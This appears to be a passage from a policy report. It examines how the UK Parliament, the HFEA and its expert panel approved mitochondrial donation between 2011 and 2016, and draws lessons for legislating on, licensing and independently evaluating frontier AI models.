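The Lords debated the regulations three weeks later, on 24 February. Lord Deben, a former Conservative minister, moved an amendment to reject them until a joint committee of both Houses had reported on safety, legality and the definitions. He said he supported mitochondrial donation in principle and would have welcomed spindle transfer, which does not require destroying embryos.

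Deben also complained that the government had put both techniques into one set of regulations, so peers could not accept one and refuse the other. Lord Patel, a doctor, replied that Parliament should not make that choice. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the debate, he said that pronuclear transfer might carry over more of the mother's mitochondria, but spindle transfer had a higher risk of chromosome errors, and nobody yet knew which was safer. This scientific answer did not address Deben's ethical point, which peers could have settled by voting on each technique separately.

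Deben also doubted that the regulations were lawful. European rules on clinical trials prohibited gene therapy trials that changed a person's inherited DNA, and Lord Brennan, a barrister, had advised that moving straight to treatment would defeat the purpose of those rules. The Attorney General had voted against the regulations in the Commons. The government answered that the rules covered medicines, and mitochondrial donation was not one. Independent advice commissioned by the Wellcome Trust, the medical charity, supported this view. By this reasoning, a new procedure could reach patients without a clinical trial because it fell outside the law on medicines.

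His last argument was that the scientists had not finished their safety experiments. The Bishop of Carlisle, speaking for the Church of England, took the same view (Church in Parliament, *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015*, 2015). He too favoured the treatment in principle, but said the Church had always asked for the tests to come before the regulations. He suspected that the coming general election explained the hurry.

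Earl Howe, the health minister in the Lords, said that waiting for complete certainty could mean waiting indefinitely. BioNews' *House of Lords gives green light to mitochondrial donation* reports his argument that families knew the technology existed and that it would be "cruel and perverse" to make them wait longer than necessary. Peers rejected the amendment by 280 votes to 48, and the regulations went through. UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) lists four bishops voting for the amendment and one against. Baroness Warnock and Baroness Harding also voted against it, and in 2026 Harding offered Warnock's 1984 report as a model for AI.

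### An expectation that the regulator would wait

Neither House had the results of the experiments the expert panel recommended in 2014. The panel had called some of them "critical", which sounded to many MPs like a reason to wait. Ellison told them this was a misunderstanding. The HFEA had explained, with the panel's agreement, that scientists could do the work before or after Parliament approved the regulations.

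In the Lords, Lord Elton asked for an assurance that the HFEA would not license anyone until the experiments were complete. Howe replied that "they must be done before treatment can take place", according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015 Debate* (2015). But he had also told peers that the HFEA, as an independent regulator, would set its own procedures for assessing applications.

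The second statement describes the law better than the first. The regulations do not mention the experiments, and no provision required the HFEA to wait for them, though a court might have found an early licence unreasonable. The panel could also change its list, and in 2013 it had already stopped treating a test in monkeys as critical, as Alton complained. Parliament was relying on the HFEA's character and record. When Alton pressed his case, another peer asked whether he had any faith in the HFEA. Alton said that it often did a good job but was "a regulator, not a legislator".

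The HFEA did wait. According to BioNews' *UK mitochondrial donation regulations introduced*, it said it would process no applications until it had convened an independent panel and its board was satisfied with the results of three outstanding tests. The arrangement worked because the HFEA already had more than 20 years of experience and little to gain from rushing. A new regulator under pressure from an industry or a government might behave differently.

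It was also unclear who was judging safety. The Department of Health's memorandum invited Parliament to consider whether the techniques were "safe enough for use in a treatment setting". Willetts told MPs that this was the HFEA's job. According to Alton, the Newcastle clinic had said that the vote was never about whether the treatment was safe. An MP could vote yes without examining the evidence, trusting either that the regulator would check safety or that the panel already had.

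### Whether the process is a model

Admirers of the process point to its many stages. In 2015 the American physician Eli Adashi and co-authors presented it as a model. Earl Howe quoted a letter in the Guardian in which Nobel laureates and others called it "exemplary and internationally admired". Viscount Ridley told peers that in other countries the decision would already have been left to the regulator, while in Britain Parliament first decided whether the regulator could take such cases.

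Critics agree that the process had many stages but doubt that they tested much. Cussins and Lowthorp, who reject the process as a model for gene editing, argue that policy must consider the social and political meaning of such technologies as well as their safety. They suggest that a wish for another British "world first" may have influenced the process, and they call some of the statistics quoted in favour of the treatment misleading. They also cite the philosopher Françoise Baylis, who describes having a genetically related child as a desire rather than a need. On that view, the regulator gave the benefit too much weight from the start.

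Their most concrete example came after the votes, in 2016, when Dieter Egli and colleagues published experiments on carryover and reversion. Egli thought the problem serious enough to postpone any use in patients. The expert panel considered it and did not think it prohibitive, and the HFEA approved clinical use less than six months after the study appeared.

Before the votes, the Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS Submission to UK Parliament's Science and Technology Committee* (2014) raised concerns about safety and modifying the human germline. The center is an American non-profit that campaigns on human biotechnology, and both Cussins and Lowthorp worked for it, so these are not independent verdicts. Some working scientists also opposed going ahead. Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell researcher, wrote to Parliament in *Dear UK Parliament and Science and Technology Committee* that the treatment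 had a noble goal but allowing it now would most likely be "a tragic mistake".

Defenders can fairly answer some of these criticisms. The panel responded to the reversion findings by recommending the treatment only for selected patients with no good alternative. The exception has also not expanded as critics feared, and more than a decade later it still covers two procedures and one group of diseases. Frank Dobson, a former health secretary, similarly told the Commons that critics had predicted scandals ever since Parliament created the HFEA and that none had occurred.

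The complaint about statistics and framing is harder to answer. Most of the people who gave Parliament evidence wanted the treatment to go ahead or had been reviewing it for years, and 90 minutes was not long enough for MPs to test their evidence. A joint committee of the kind Deben proposed could have questioned Egli, Knoepfler and the Newcastle team in public within a few months. The HFEA did not approve the treatment until December 2016, so a short inquiry probably would not have delayed any patient's treatment.

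### What an AI statute would have to forbid and define

An AI law on the British pattern would begin with a ban, and its drafters would have to decide what to forbid. The 1990 Act covers both creating an embryo and placing it in a woman. The nearest equivalents are training a frontier model and releasing it to other people. A legislature could require a licence to train models above a certain size and make it an offence to release one that is not "permitted". Developers could then build and test a model whose release was still illegal, much as researchers in Newcastle studied embryos for ten years before the law changed.

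That separation protects the public less well in AI. An embryo in a dish affects nobody outside the laboratory, and researchers must stop growing it within 14 days. A company can use an unreleased model on its own systems for months, and a thief who copies the weights has the whole model. The statute would need rules for internal use and security as well as for release.

When Parliament wrote its definition in 2008, no British clinic was offering mitochondrial donation, so the ban did not take away a treatment that patients were already getting there. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI models, and a legislature could hardly make those models illegal. It would have to ban only more capable models, and do so before developers built them. The ban would also be harder to enforce, because one person can publish an open-weight model from any country, while placing an embryo in a woman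 takes a clinic, a doctor and a patient.

Defining what to forbid is harder still. The 2015 Regulations are precise because they describe a physical procedure. An inspector can check whose eggs the clinic used and which DNA went into which egg. A law can't define "able to help someone attack a power grid" as precisely, because the result depends on who tests the model, what tools it has and how hard the testers try. Training compute, which California and the EU use, is easier to measure, but it indicates only roughly what a model can do.

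Parts of the British wording would still transfer to AI. The rule that nobody may alter an egg after the procedure suggests licensing one exact version of a model. A regulator can identify a set of weights by a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone retrains them, and the licence could lapse when the fingerprint changes. The fingerprint would not reveal a new tool or a weaker filter around the same weights, so the licence would have to list tools and filters separately. Limiting a licence to a stated purpose could work for a model that a company supplies only to vetted security teams. It would have little effect on a general chatbot, which people use for almost anything, and none on open weights.

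The regulations also suggest how to divide the work between a legislature and a regulator. Parliament decided what kind of procedure to allow, for what purpose and for whom, and left the acceptable level of carryover to the HFEA. An AI statute could likewise name the categories of danger and require a licence, but leave a regulator to set and revise the tests. If the legislature wrote the tests into the law, it would risk repeating the mistake with polar body transfer, and much sooner, because AI methods change within months.

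### What a vote adds to an executive order

Unlike an executive order on its own, a statute can create a criminal offence, set up a regulator with power to refuse approval, and give a company a right of appeal. The order that President Trump signed in June 2026 does none of these, and a later president could revoke it without anyone else's consent. Reversing the British exception would take a new decision by ministers and Parliament. The 2008 Act also prevents ministers from extending the treatment to infertility. American companies and voters have no similar assurance about how officials will use their influence over the release of AI models.

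A vote also leaves a public record. Anyone can look up how each MP voted, read the arguments they heard and check Howe's promise about the experiments against what the HFEA later did. Even people who lost the argument in 2015 knew what the rules were and who was responsible for them. By contrast, the public cannot read the White House's August framework.

The British votes gave the HFEA permission to decide, within limits set by people outside it. A legislature can't be relied on for better technical judgement. The Commons debate included errors about the biology, and Luciana Berger, who led for the opposition, could not say whether the treatment would prevent mitochondrial disease caused by nuclear genes (it does not). Legislators can also prevent a regulator from deciding at all, as the US Congress did when it stopped the FDA from considering applications to modify human embryos.

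A legislature also could not vote on every model. Seven years passed between the 2008 Act and the regulations, whereas the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. Lawmakers would have to vote on a category of models and leave individual releases to a regulator, so their instructions to the regulator would matter more than Parliament's did in 2015. Parliament trusted the HFEA to wait for the experiments. An AI statute could instead forbid any licence until the regulator had published the results of specified kinds of tests. That would replace a minister's assurance with a legal duty, but developers would press for exemptions whenever the testing ran late.

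## The expert panel and its four reviews

Ministers and the HFEA relied on an expert panel to judge the laboratory evidence on mitochondrial donation. Its five or six members, all scientists or doctors, reviewed the evidence in 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016. The panel could not permit or refuse anything, but the HFEA would not accept a clinic's application until the panel had reported. American and British bodies now examine frontier AI models in a similar way. Some have better access to the technology than the panel had, but no regulator has to consider their findings and approve a model before its release.

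### Who asked for the reviews

In February 2011 the health secretary asked the HFEA for a scientific review to help him decide whether to consult the public on new regulations. The HFEA had a standing committee that followed advances in the field and had discussed the techniques in 2010, but it set up a separate panel because, according to its *Call for evidence* (2011), the request needed a broader review. Scientists had until 15 March to send evidence, the panel held a workshop ten days later, and its report went to ministers in April.

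Ministers also commissioned the next two reviews, each before a further step towards changing the law. By 2016 the law had changed, and the HFEA commissioned the fourth review to inform its own decision.

| Review | Commissioned by | Decision ahead | Chair | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | Health secretary | Whether to consult the public on regulations | Neva Haites | 6 |
| March 2013 | Health secretary | Whether to draft regulations | Neva Haites | 5 |
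| June 2014 | Health secretary | Whether to seek Parliament's approval | Andy Greenfield | 5 |
| November 2016 | HFEA | Whether to allow use in patients | Andy Greenfield | 6 |

Two members served on all four panels: Peter Braude, a gynaecologist and embryologist at King's College London, and Robin Lovell-Badge, a geneticist and stem-cell biologist. Anneke Lucassen of the University of Southampton served on the first three. Nobody from the Newcastle team was a member. The HFEA's *Scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods* (2013) says the regulator chose people with broad expertise and "no direct interests in the outcome of the review". Jane Ellison, the public health minister, told MPs in 2015 that the rule excluded any "direct or commercial interest", according to Parallel Parliament.

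The panel's remit covered only safety and efficacy, leaving the ethics to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and the HFEA's public dialogue. This division was hard to maintain because the acceptable level of risk depends partly on the value of the benefit. Braude told MPs that the panel had weighed a small risk against the "inevitability" of a mother passing on her mutation. But using a donor egg would also prevent that, so the comparison depends on how much a genetic link to the child matters. The Nuffield Council had left scientists to judge whether the techniques were acceptably safe, and neither group was responsible for deciding openly how much evidence would be enough.

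### The 2014 review, step by step

The government asked for the third review in February 2014, while it was consulting the public on draft regulations. On 7 March the panel issued a call for evidence. The HFEA put it on its website and sent it to more than 41 experts and 26 professional bodies, inviting them to pass it on. Anyone could submit published studies, unpublished research or a statement by 21 March.

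The HFEA's *Third scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods* (2014) lists by author the 17 submissions the panel received. The Newcastle team sent a statement and a forthcoming journal article. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, who led the work on spindle transfer in Oregon, sent a letter. Opponents also wrote, including the stem-cell researcher Paul Knoepfler, the Family Research Council in Washington, and the Center for Genetics and Society with 52 co-signatories. Panel members also searched the journals and added about 25 articles to the list.

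On 4 April the panel held a workshop with seven outside experts. Patrick Chinnery, Mary Herbert and Douglas Turnbull came from Newcastle. The others were Mitalipov, Iain Johnston of Imperial College London, the evolutionary biologist Edward Morrow, and Evan Snyder, who had just chaired an American hearing on the same techniques for the FDA. The experts presented their work and discussed it with the panel, which later wrote to other researchers to clarify particular points. The panel met three times in all.

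The report came out in June. It explained the reasoning on each technique and included a table of every experiment the panel had recommended since 2011, showing which were finished and which the panel had dropped.

Outsiders could not check everything the panel relied on, because some of its data was unpublished. In 2013 Newcastle sent the panel a confidential statement on progress with the experiments the panel had requested. In October 2014 Lovell-Badge told MPs that the Newcastle data he had seen suggested pronuclear transfer was probably more efficient than spindle transfer, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014). The Newcastle team did not publish its main results until June 2016, so MPs had to rely on his account when they voted.

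The HFEA's records were good but incomplete. It published the non-confidential evidence from 2011 and the minutes of the 2011 and 2013 meetings. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* shows that the 2014 minutes were still not online at the start of February 2015, just before the Commons vote. Lord Alton had been trying to find out when the panel first learned of a research abstract from 2003. The government replied that members had emailed each other about it in September 2014, three months after finishing the third review.

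### What changed in 2016

The HFEA recalled the panel in 2016, as it had said it would, after three research groups, including Newcastle's, published new results. It announced that the remit now specifically included whether the panel's 2014 recommendations "have been met", so the panel was checking results against tests it had set itself. This kept the standard consistent, but a new group might have asked whether those were the right tests.

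Greenfield, Braude and Lovell-Badge returned to the panel. It also included Caroline Ogilvie of King's College London, whom the HFEA described as a previous member, and two newcomers, the clinical geneticist Frances Flinter and Tony Perry of the University of Bath. The call for evidence was open for only eight days in July, according to the HFEA's report, but the panel went on to meet five times and was still hearing from researchers in October. Besides Herbert, Turnbull and Mitalipov, it heard from Dieter Egli, whose experiments on reversion had led him to urge delay, and John Zhang, whose team had just reported the first birth after spindle transfer.

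More of the evidence was confidential this time. Newcastle supplied three sets of unpublished data, and groups in Oregon and Maastricht supplied unpublished manuscripts. Scientists often keep results private until a journal accepts them, so the panel could either read this evidence in confidence or wait for publication.

The secrecy of one exchange is harder to defend. Morrow and his Sussex colleague Fiona Ingleby had posted a reanalysis of gene activity in embryos after pronuclear transfer. Herbert and two scientists at the Francis Crick Institute in London, who had worked on the Newcastle study, sent the panel a reply marked confidential, so the public could read the criticism but not the response. The HFEA could have asked for a publishable version, since the reply concerned a study already in print.

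The review appeared at the end of November and supported cautious use. The same day, Newcastle University's *Review welcomed as "a step closer to reproductive choice"* (2016) praised its findings and reported that the Newcastle team was preparing to apply for a licence.

### How independent the panel was

Greenfield was a member of the HFEA while he chaired the last two reviews. This mattered more in 2016, when the panel was advising the HFEA itself, than in 2014, when ministers and Parliament would make the next decision. Braude had assured MPs in 2014 that "the panel is not the HFEA" and that its members had no affiliations that would lead them to favour either result. The HFEA had no commercial interest in the result, but a chair from outside the HFEA would have made that assurance easier to accept.

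The field was also small. Half of the 2016 panel (Braude, Flinter and Ogilvie) had posts at King's College London or its partner hospital trust, Guy's and St Thomas'. Lovell-Badge worked at the Crick, as did two of the people who wrote the confidential reply to Morrow. The Crick is a large institute, and a shared employer does not show bias. But a rule against direct interests does not exclude such ties, and the report did not discuss them.

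Flinter's position shows how narrow the rule was. In June 2014 she had declared to the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with expert comment, that she saw patients who might benefit from the treatment and had served on the Nuffield Council's working party. Ellison then quoted her in the Commons as saying that no other medical technology had received so much scientific review. There was a good reason to appoint her, because a doctor who treats affected families knows things a laboratory scientist does not, but she had already praised the thoroughness of the process she was joining.

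Some MPs objected to giving experts such a large role. In a debate on 1 September 2014, Fiona Bruce warned against leaving the final decision to "technocrats, possibly behind closed doors", according to Hansard (2014), the official record of Parliament. Sir William Cash added that the field had a long history of "packing of committees". Neither MP accused a member of this panel of a conflict of interest in that exchange.

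Morrow thought a child's nuclear DNA might work badly with mitochondria from an unrelated donor, and he told the Commons committee that the panel had "underplayed" the risk. He cited a statistical analysis of 61 studies in 29 species that had found an effect from such mismatches. Lovell-Badge replied that the strongest results came from inbred laboratory animals, whereas people of different ancestry routinely have children together without any sign of the problem. Morrow answered that other studies had found the effect without inbreeding.

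The panel invited Morrow to the workshop, gave the issue three pages in the 2014 report, and recommended that clinics consider matching the donor's mitochondrial type to the mother's. Braude thought the panel had spent too long on it. Morrow had a fair hearing by most standards, but the panel's own members judged whether they had answered him.

Braude and Lovell-Badge defended the process in an open letter to Knoepfler, which BioNews republished as *Response to open letter on mitochondrial transfer*. They pointed out that the FDA's advisers had held a day-and-a-half hearing, while the British panel had studied the evidence for more than three years and had let opponents argue their case in person. The panel's advice was unanimous. They also argued that critics wanted this treatment to carry almost no risk, yet accepted embryo testing, which can leave a child with far more mutant DNA than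 carryover from this treatment would.

The panel also had a practical reason to hear from researchers who hoped to offer the treatment, because few other people had the necessary knowledge. All the researchers it interviewed in 2013 worked in Newcastle, Oregon or New York. If it had excluded anyone who hoped to offer the treatment, it would have had little evidence about pronuclear transfer in human embryos. This justified hearing from the Newcastle team, but not relying on the team's results without asking another laboratory to repeat them.

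The panel had a partial substitute for such a repeat in the work of rival groups. In 2016, Newcastle and two rivals working on spindle transfer, Egli's group and Mitalipov's, all reported reversion in some of their stem-cell lines. Newcastle had therefore disclosed a result that did not help its case. On this record, the panel looks independent of the Newcastle clinic, though it relied heavily on the clinic's data.

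### Who reviews AI models

The panel read what researchers sent and questioned them about it, but never ran an experiment itself. The bodies that review frontier models can usually test them directly, so they rely less on the developer's own results, but they need the developer's cooperation to get access.

In the United States, CAISI tests models that companies agree to supply, as they did under the agreements of May 2026. The June executive order left CAISI out, so the order does not settle what the centre may see or who may redact or delay its findings. When CAISI tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable that month, it was Anthropic that reported the verdict. CAISI cannot refuse a release, but it belongs to the department that imposed the export controls on Fable, so companies have reason to take its concerns seriously.

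The UK's AI Security Institute also works by agreement with developers, and its findings are not binding. Its freedom to publish presumably depends on the terms of each agreement.

Anthropic has gone further with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, the company announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR can therefore look for problems that Anthropic has not chosen to show it, which the HFEA's panel could not do with Newcastle.

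Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison fits the staff's access better than their authority. Regulators choose the examiners and can order a bank to change its practices, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires Anthropic to act on METR's findings.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Asking for a delay is weaker than a veto, but an assessor that wants to keep its access may find it hard to refuse, and a delay of a few weeks could hold back a warning until after the model's release. As at Anthropic, no law makes the findings binding.

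METR now works inside both companies, much as Braude and Lovell-Badge sat on every panel. Within the limits of confidentiality, it can compare the two and apply what it learns at one to the other. But a problem that its methods fail to detect may go unnoticed at both. A regulator could reduce that risk by appointing the assessors itself and changing some of them for each review. It would also need a wider rule on interests than the HFEA's, covering investments, funding and recent jobs at a developer or its rivals.

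The British panel's findings were not binding, but they mattered because the HFEA had promised to wait for them and could refuse a licence afterwards. METR's report on a model, which is also not binding, goes to the public and to the company that wants to sell the model, and that company decides whether to release it.

An open call for evidence would be easier to copy. The panel allowed two weeks for submissions in 2014 and about a week in 2016, so a call would fit within the 30 days that the American framework gives officials to examine a model. Outsiders could not test an unreleased model, but they could send in jailbreaks that had worked on earlier ones or point out dangers that the planned tests did not cover. The developer would have to let the government announce the review, and companies that keep their release plans secret would probably resist this.

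## How the evidence thresholds were set and changed

The expert panel kept a list of experiments that researchers should finish before any clinic treated a patient with mitochondrial donation. At each review, it also gave a verdict in words on the evidence so far, but it never set a numerical safety threshold. Between 2011 and 2016, the panel dropped one experiment from the list and added another. It first reported no sign of danger, and later called the treatment safe enough for some patients in the same year that it received its most worrying result.

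### Critical and desirable experiments

The HFEA's *Scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods to avoid mitochondrial disease* (2013) reports that the panel called three experiments "critical" in its first review, in April 2011. The first was spindle transfer on human eggs, followed by fertilisation. The second was pronuclear transfer on normally fertilised human eggs, with the embryos compared with ordinary IVF embryos. The third was pronuclear transfer in monkeys, to show that the offspring were normal. The panel wanted all three results before anyone judged the techniques safe for patients.

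The two human experiments were meant to fill gaps left by earlier research. Some groups working on spindle transfer prompted eggs to divide without sperm, which let them measure carryover but could not show whether the eggs would fertilise properly. The Newcastle team could at first use only abnormally fertilised eggs, such as those with three pronuclei, which it rebuilt to contain the normal two. These reached the blastocyst stage, at five or six days, about half as often as the comparison embryos. Abnormally fertilised eggs often stop developing anyway, so nobody could tell how much harm the procedure had done.

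The panel classed other experiments as "desirable", so treatment did not have to wait for them. They included checks on chromosomes and gene activity, and tests of freezing, which would let the mother and the donor produce eggs at different times. The panel also put experiments on eggs from women with mitochondrial disease in this group, although some experts it consulted in 2014 thought they would be the "gold standard". Most researchers tracked carryover using harmless differences between two women's mitochondrial DNA, but a disease-causing mutation might behave differently.

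According to the HFEA's 2014 review, the panel objected to making those experiments compulsory for practical and ethical reasons. Scientists knew of about 300 mutations and could not test them all. The women would also need extra hormone treatment for research that might not help them have a child. Someone suggested using some of a patient's embryos for research and freezing the rest for her own treatment, but the panel still did not consider the work obligatory.

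Donated eggs were scarce even for the critical experiments. Douglas Turnbull of Newcastle called their supply "the major limiting factor for our work" when he responded to the 2011 review in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the report on mitochondrial disease*. The table shows how the list of critical experiments changed.

| Experiment | 2011 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
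| Spindle transfer in human eggs that are then fertilised | Critical | Published, but the panel wants follow-up | As in 2013 | Oregon group reports better results |
| Pronuclear transfer in normally fertilised human eggs | Critical | Under way | Under way, still unpublished | Newcastle publishes results |
| Pronuclear transfer in monkeys, with normal offspring | Critical | Dropped | Not required | Not required |
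| How carried-over mitochondrial DNA spreads between cells | Not listed | Added as critical | Critical | Three groups report, with mixed results |

By 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon had completed the spindle transfer experiment on 65 human eggs. About half fertilised abnormally, but the others grew into blastocysts at about the same rate as untouched eggs. The panel accepted that the group had done what it asked, but kept the experiment on the list because it wanted better efficiency and confirmation. For pronuclear transfer, the panel wanted full details, "preferably published", before making any assessment.

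### Why the panel dropped the monkey study

By 2013 nobody had managed pronuclear transfer in monkeys, and unpublished work suggested that fertilised macaque eggs did not survive the procedure well. Macaque eggs also reacted differently from human eggs to freezing and to spindle transfer, so the panel concluded that the macaque might be a poor model. The panel thought the results could even be misleading, and that primate experiments were hard to justify if they were unlikely to be informative.

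Macaques born after spindle transfer offered a partial substitute. Four males born in 2009 were healthy at age three, and less than 1 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in their blood and skin came from the mother's egg. By 2016 the group had five healthy animals, and several females were pregnant by the males. But the HFEA's 2014 review estimated that about 40 offspring, from more than five genetic types, would be needed to rule out a harmful mismatch between nuclear and mitochondrial DNA.

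The panel's reasons were respectable, but its decision let pronuclear transfer, the technique Newcastle would use, reach patients before it had produced any primate births. The best whole-animal evidence came from mice, in which researchers had used the technique since the 1980s. The failures in macaques could mean that the macaque was a poor guide to humans, or that the procedure was harder on primate embryos than it seemed. The panel favoured the first explanation because pronuclear transfer worked in human embryos, although researchers had followed those only through their first days.

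The experiment that the panel added in 2013 used cells rather than animals. Researchers were to compare individual cells within an early embryo to see whether some received more of the mother's mitochondria than others. They were also to grow stem cells from the embryos, turn some into tissues such as muscle, and check whether the mother's share of the mitochondrial DNA increased. In 2014 the panel described stem cells as "more informative" than further primate work. The body of the 2014 report listed this experiment among the critical ones, but the summary did not.

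### The 2 per cent figure

Supporters of the treatment often cited carryover of less than 2 per cent, a figure that began as a laboratory result. According to a letter in evidence published by the HFEA (2011), one of its committees heard in May 2010 that embryos made by pronuclear transfer contained on average less than 2 per cent of the original egg's mitochondrial DNA. In 2013 the panel put carryover at up to 2 per cent for pronuclear transfer and 0.3 per cent for spindle transfer.

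Mathematical modelling published by David Samuels and colleagues in 2013 gave a medical reason for the 2 per cent figure. They considered a disease that appears when about 60 per cent of a person's mitochondrial DNA is mutant, which is fairly typical. The chance of the disease returning, in the child or in later generations, was significant if the embryo started with more than 5 per cent mutant DNA, and fell dramatically below that level. The panel drew on this work when it wrote that a child was unlikely to show signs of disease if carryover was below 2 per cent, which left some margin below the 5 per cent level in the model.

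The HFEA's 2013 review acknowledged the model's limits. At least one mutation had caused illness at a level below 10 per cent. The model also did not account for the possibility of one type of mitochondrial DNA copying itself faster than the other, though the panel saw little evidence of this at the time.

Low carryover in the embryo also did not guarantee a low level in a daughter's eggs. In two female macaque fetuses produced by spindle transfer, the body tissues contained little or none of the mother's mitochondrial DNA, but 2 of the 24 eggs examined contained about 15 per cent. Carryover below 2 per cent meant that an embryo started with few mutant copies, but this could protect the child only if the proportion stayed low.

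### "Does not suggest" that the techniques are unsafe

The panel's verdict hardly changed in the first three reviews. Each time, it found that the evidence "does not suggest that these techniques are unsafe", in the words of the HFEA's 2014 report. A new treatment can pass this test because few people have studied it, and the panel acknowledged in 2011 that it had relatively few data. The wording suited the decisions ministers faced, but it did not authorise treatment, and each report asked for more experiments first.

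Supporters tended to quote only the encouraging half of the panel's verdict. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to HFEA's third scientific review*, Sarah Norcross of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports fertility and genetics research, shortened the verdict to "not unsafe" and called this "as good as it gets" for a new technique of this kind. Robert Meadowcroft, whose muscular dystrophy charity had long funded the Newcastle team, said the HFEA had found "no evidence that the techniques could be unsafe". That goes further than the panel's report, which discussed several ways the techniques could be unsafe.

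### The three studies of 2016

Hyslop and colleagues published the Newcastle results in June 2016. They had moved the transfer from shortly before the first cell division to about eight hours after injecting the sperm, which raised survival from 59 to 92 per cent. Carryover was below 2 per cent in 79 per cent of the blastocysts and never above 5 per cent. According to the HFEA's 2016 review, the team found no significant difference between these embryos and ordinary ones in chromosome errors or gene activity.

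Edward Morrow and Fiona Ingleby, the Sussex biologists who reanalysed the gene activity data, argued that this conclusion was premature without enough data for proper statistical modelling. The panel answered that getting enough data would probably take large numbers of human embryos, which was "neither feasible nor ethically unproblematic". Both points are fair. The team had made the comparison the panel asked for in 2011, but a small study that finds no difference may have missed one.

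In Oregon, Kang and colleagues from Mitalipov's group performed spindle transfer on eggs from healthy donors and from four women with harmful mutations. About 75 per cent of the fertilised eggs became blastocysts, a rate similar to the comparison group's. The patients' eggs produced only six blastocysts, of which four were good enough to place in a womb. In New York, Yamada and colleagues from Dieter Egli's group studied what happened to the mitochondrial DNA after spindle transfer. They prompted their eggs to divide without sperm, so their work provided little evidence about fertilisation.

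All three groups also grew stem-cell lines from their embryos. A line is a population of cells that researchers keep growing by periodically moving some to a fresh dish. Each move is called a passage. In most lines the mother's mitochondrial DNA stayed rare or disappeared, but in five it increased.

| Study | Method | Carryover in embryos | Lines with reversion | What happened in those lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
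| Hyslop, Newcastle | Pronuclear transfer, normal fertilisation | Below 2% in 79% of blastocysts | 1 of 5 | Came from an embryo with 4% carryover; levels rose and varied widely by passage 12 |
| Yamada, New York | Spindle transfer, no sperm | 0.2% on average | 1 of 8 | Rose from 1.3% to 53.2% by passage 36, then fell to 1% by passage 59 |
| Kang, Oregon | Spindle transfer, normal fertilisation | Below 1% | 3 of 18 | The mother's type became the only one detectable |

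Together, the studies found reversion in 5 of 31 lines, or 16 per cent. With so few lines, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 34 per cent. Even that range may be too narrow, because it assumes that every line had the same chance of reverting, although the groups used different techniques and different pairings of mitochondrial DNA. The Newcastle group also stopped studying one of its five lines after the second passage, too early to tell whether it would revert.

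Keeping carryover low did not reliably prevent reversion. The Newcastle line that reverted came from the embryo with the most carryover, but the lines that reverted in New York and Oregon started with much less. Choosing a donor with similar mitochondrial DNA did not reliably prevent reversion either. The donor and mother for the reverted Newcastle line had mitochondrial DNA from the same broad family, while the three stable lines all combined different families.

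Kang and colleagues had a possible explanation for two of their three lines. The mother's and donor's mitochondrial DNA differed by a single letter in the region where copying starts. In laboratory tests, the donor's version produced only a quarter as much of the primer that begins copying as the mother's did. The mother's type might therefore multiply faster, the possibility the earlier modelling had left out.

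### Why cell lines are a poor guide to a fetus

Reversion in 16 per cent of cell lines does not mean that 16 per cent of children would be affected. Researchers derive these stem cells from a few cells in an embryo, at a stage that lasts only hours, and then grow them for months. The stem cells contain few copies of mitochondrial DNA, so chance alone can change the proportions quickly. Their mitochondria are also immature and do little work, so a stem cell in a dish may be little affected if most of them are faulty, unlike a heart or muscle cell, which depends on its mitochondria.

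A dish also lacks the hormones, immune system and neighbouring tissues that surround cells in a fetus. These differences might make reversion rarer or more common in a pregnancy. Mitalipov told the panel that he had not seen it in stem cells from mice or macaques, so human stem cells might be unusual. But Yamada and colleagues found that the proportions could also shift after stem cells had turned into heart muscle or connective tissue cells. They used lines in which reversion was already well advanced, so this was not a good test of what would happen in a fetus either.

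The panel's caution about the stem cells was justified, but it did not fit well with its earlier advice. In 2014 the panel had preferred stem-cell experiments to monkey experiments, but in 2016 it warned that stem-cell experiments were not necessarily reliable. It had known some of the limits since 2013, when it noted that the cells have few mitochondria and do not need them to function. The panel also called the stable cell lines "reassuring", although stable lines in a dish are no better a guide to what happens in a fetus than unstable ones.

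The panel's evidence from pregnancies was limited to two fetuses from a pregnancy that failed after pronuclear transfer for infertility, and one baby born after spindle transfer. None showed obvious reversion, which the panel found encouraging. But three cases could not rule out even a fairly common problem. If reversion affected 16 per cent of pregnancies, there would still be about a 59 per cent chance of seeing none in three cases.

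### "Sufficiently safe" for fewer patients

The panel considered recommending a delay until scientists understood reversion better and could reduce it. It rejected this as "too cautious", because families had a real need and the risks might be small. Prenatal tests could also detect some problems, though the panel admitted that a sample might not represent the whole fetus and that some women would refuse the tests. It concluded in the HFEA's 2016 review that the methods were "sufficiently safe to proceed cautiously and in restricted circumstances".

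This test was stricter than the earlier one. The panel now had to conclude that the evidence was good enough for treatment, and it did so by comparing the treatment's risks with those of the alternatives. In 2014 it had written of the prospect of "eliminating, and not just reducing" the risk of disease, but by 2016 it recommended the treatment only as a way of reducing that risk.

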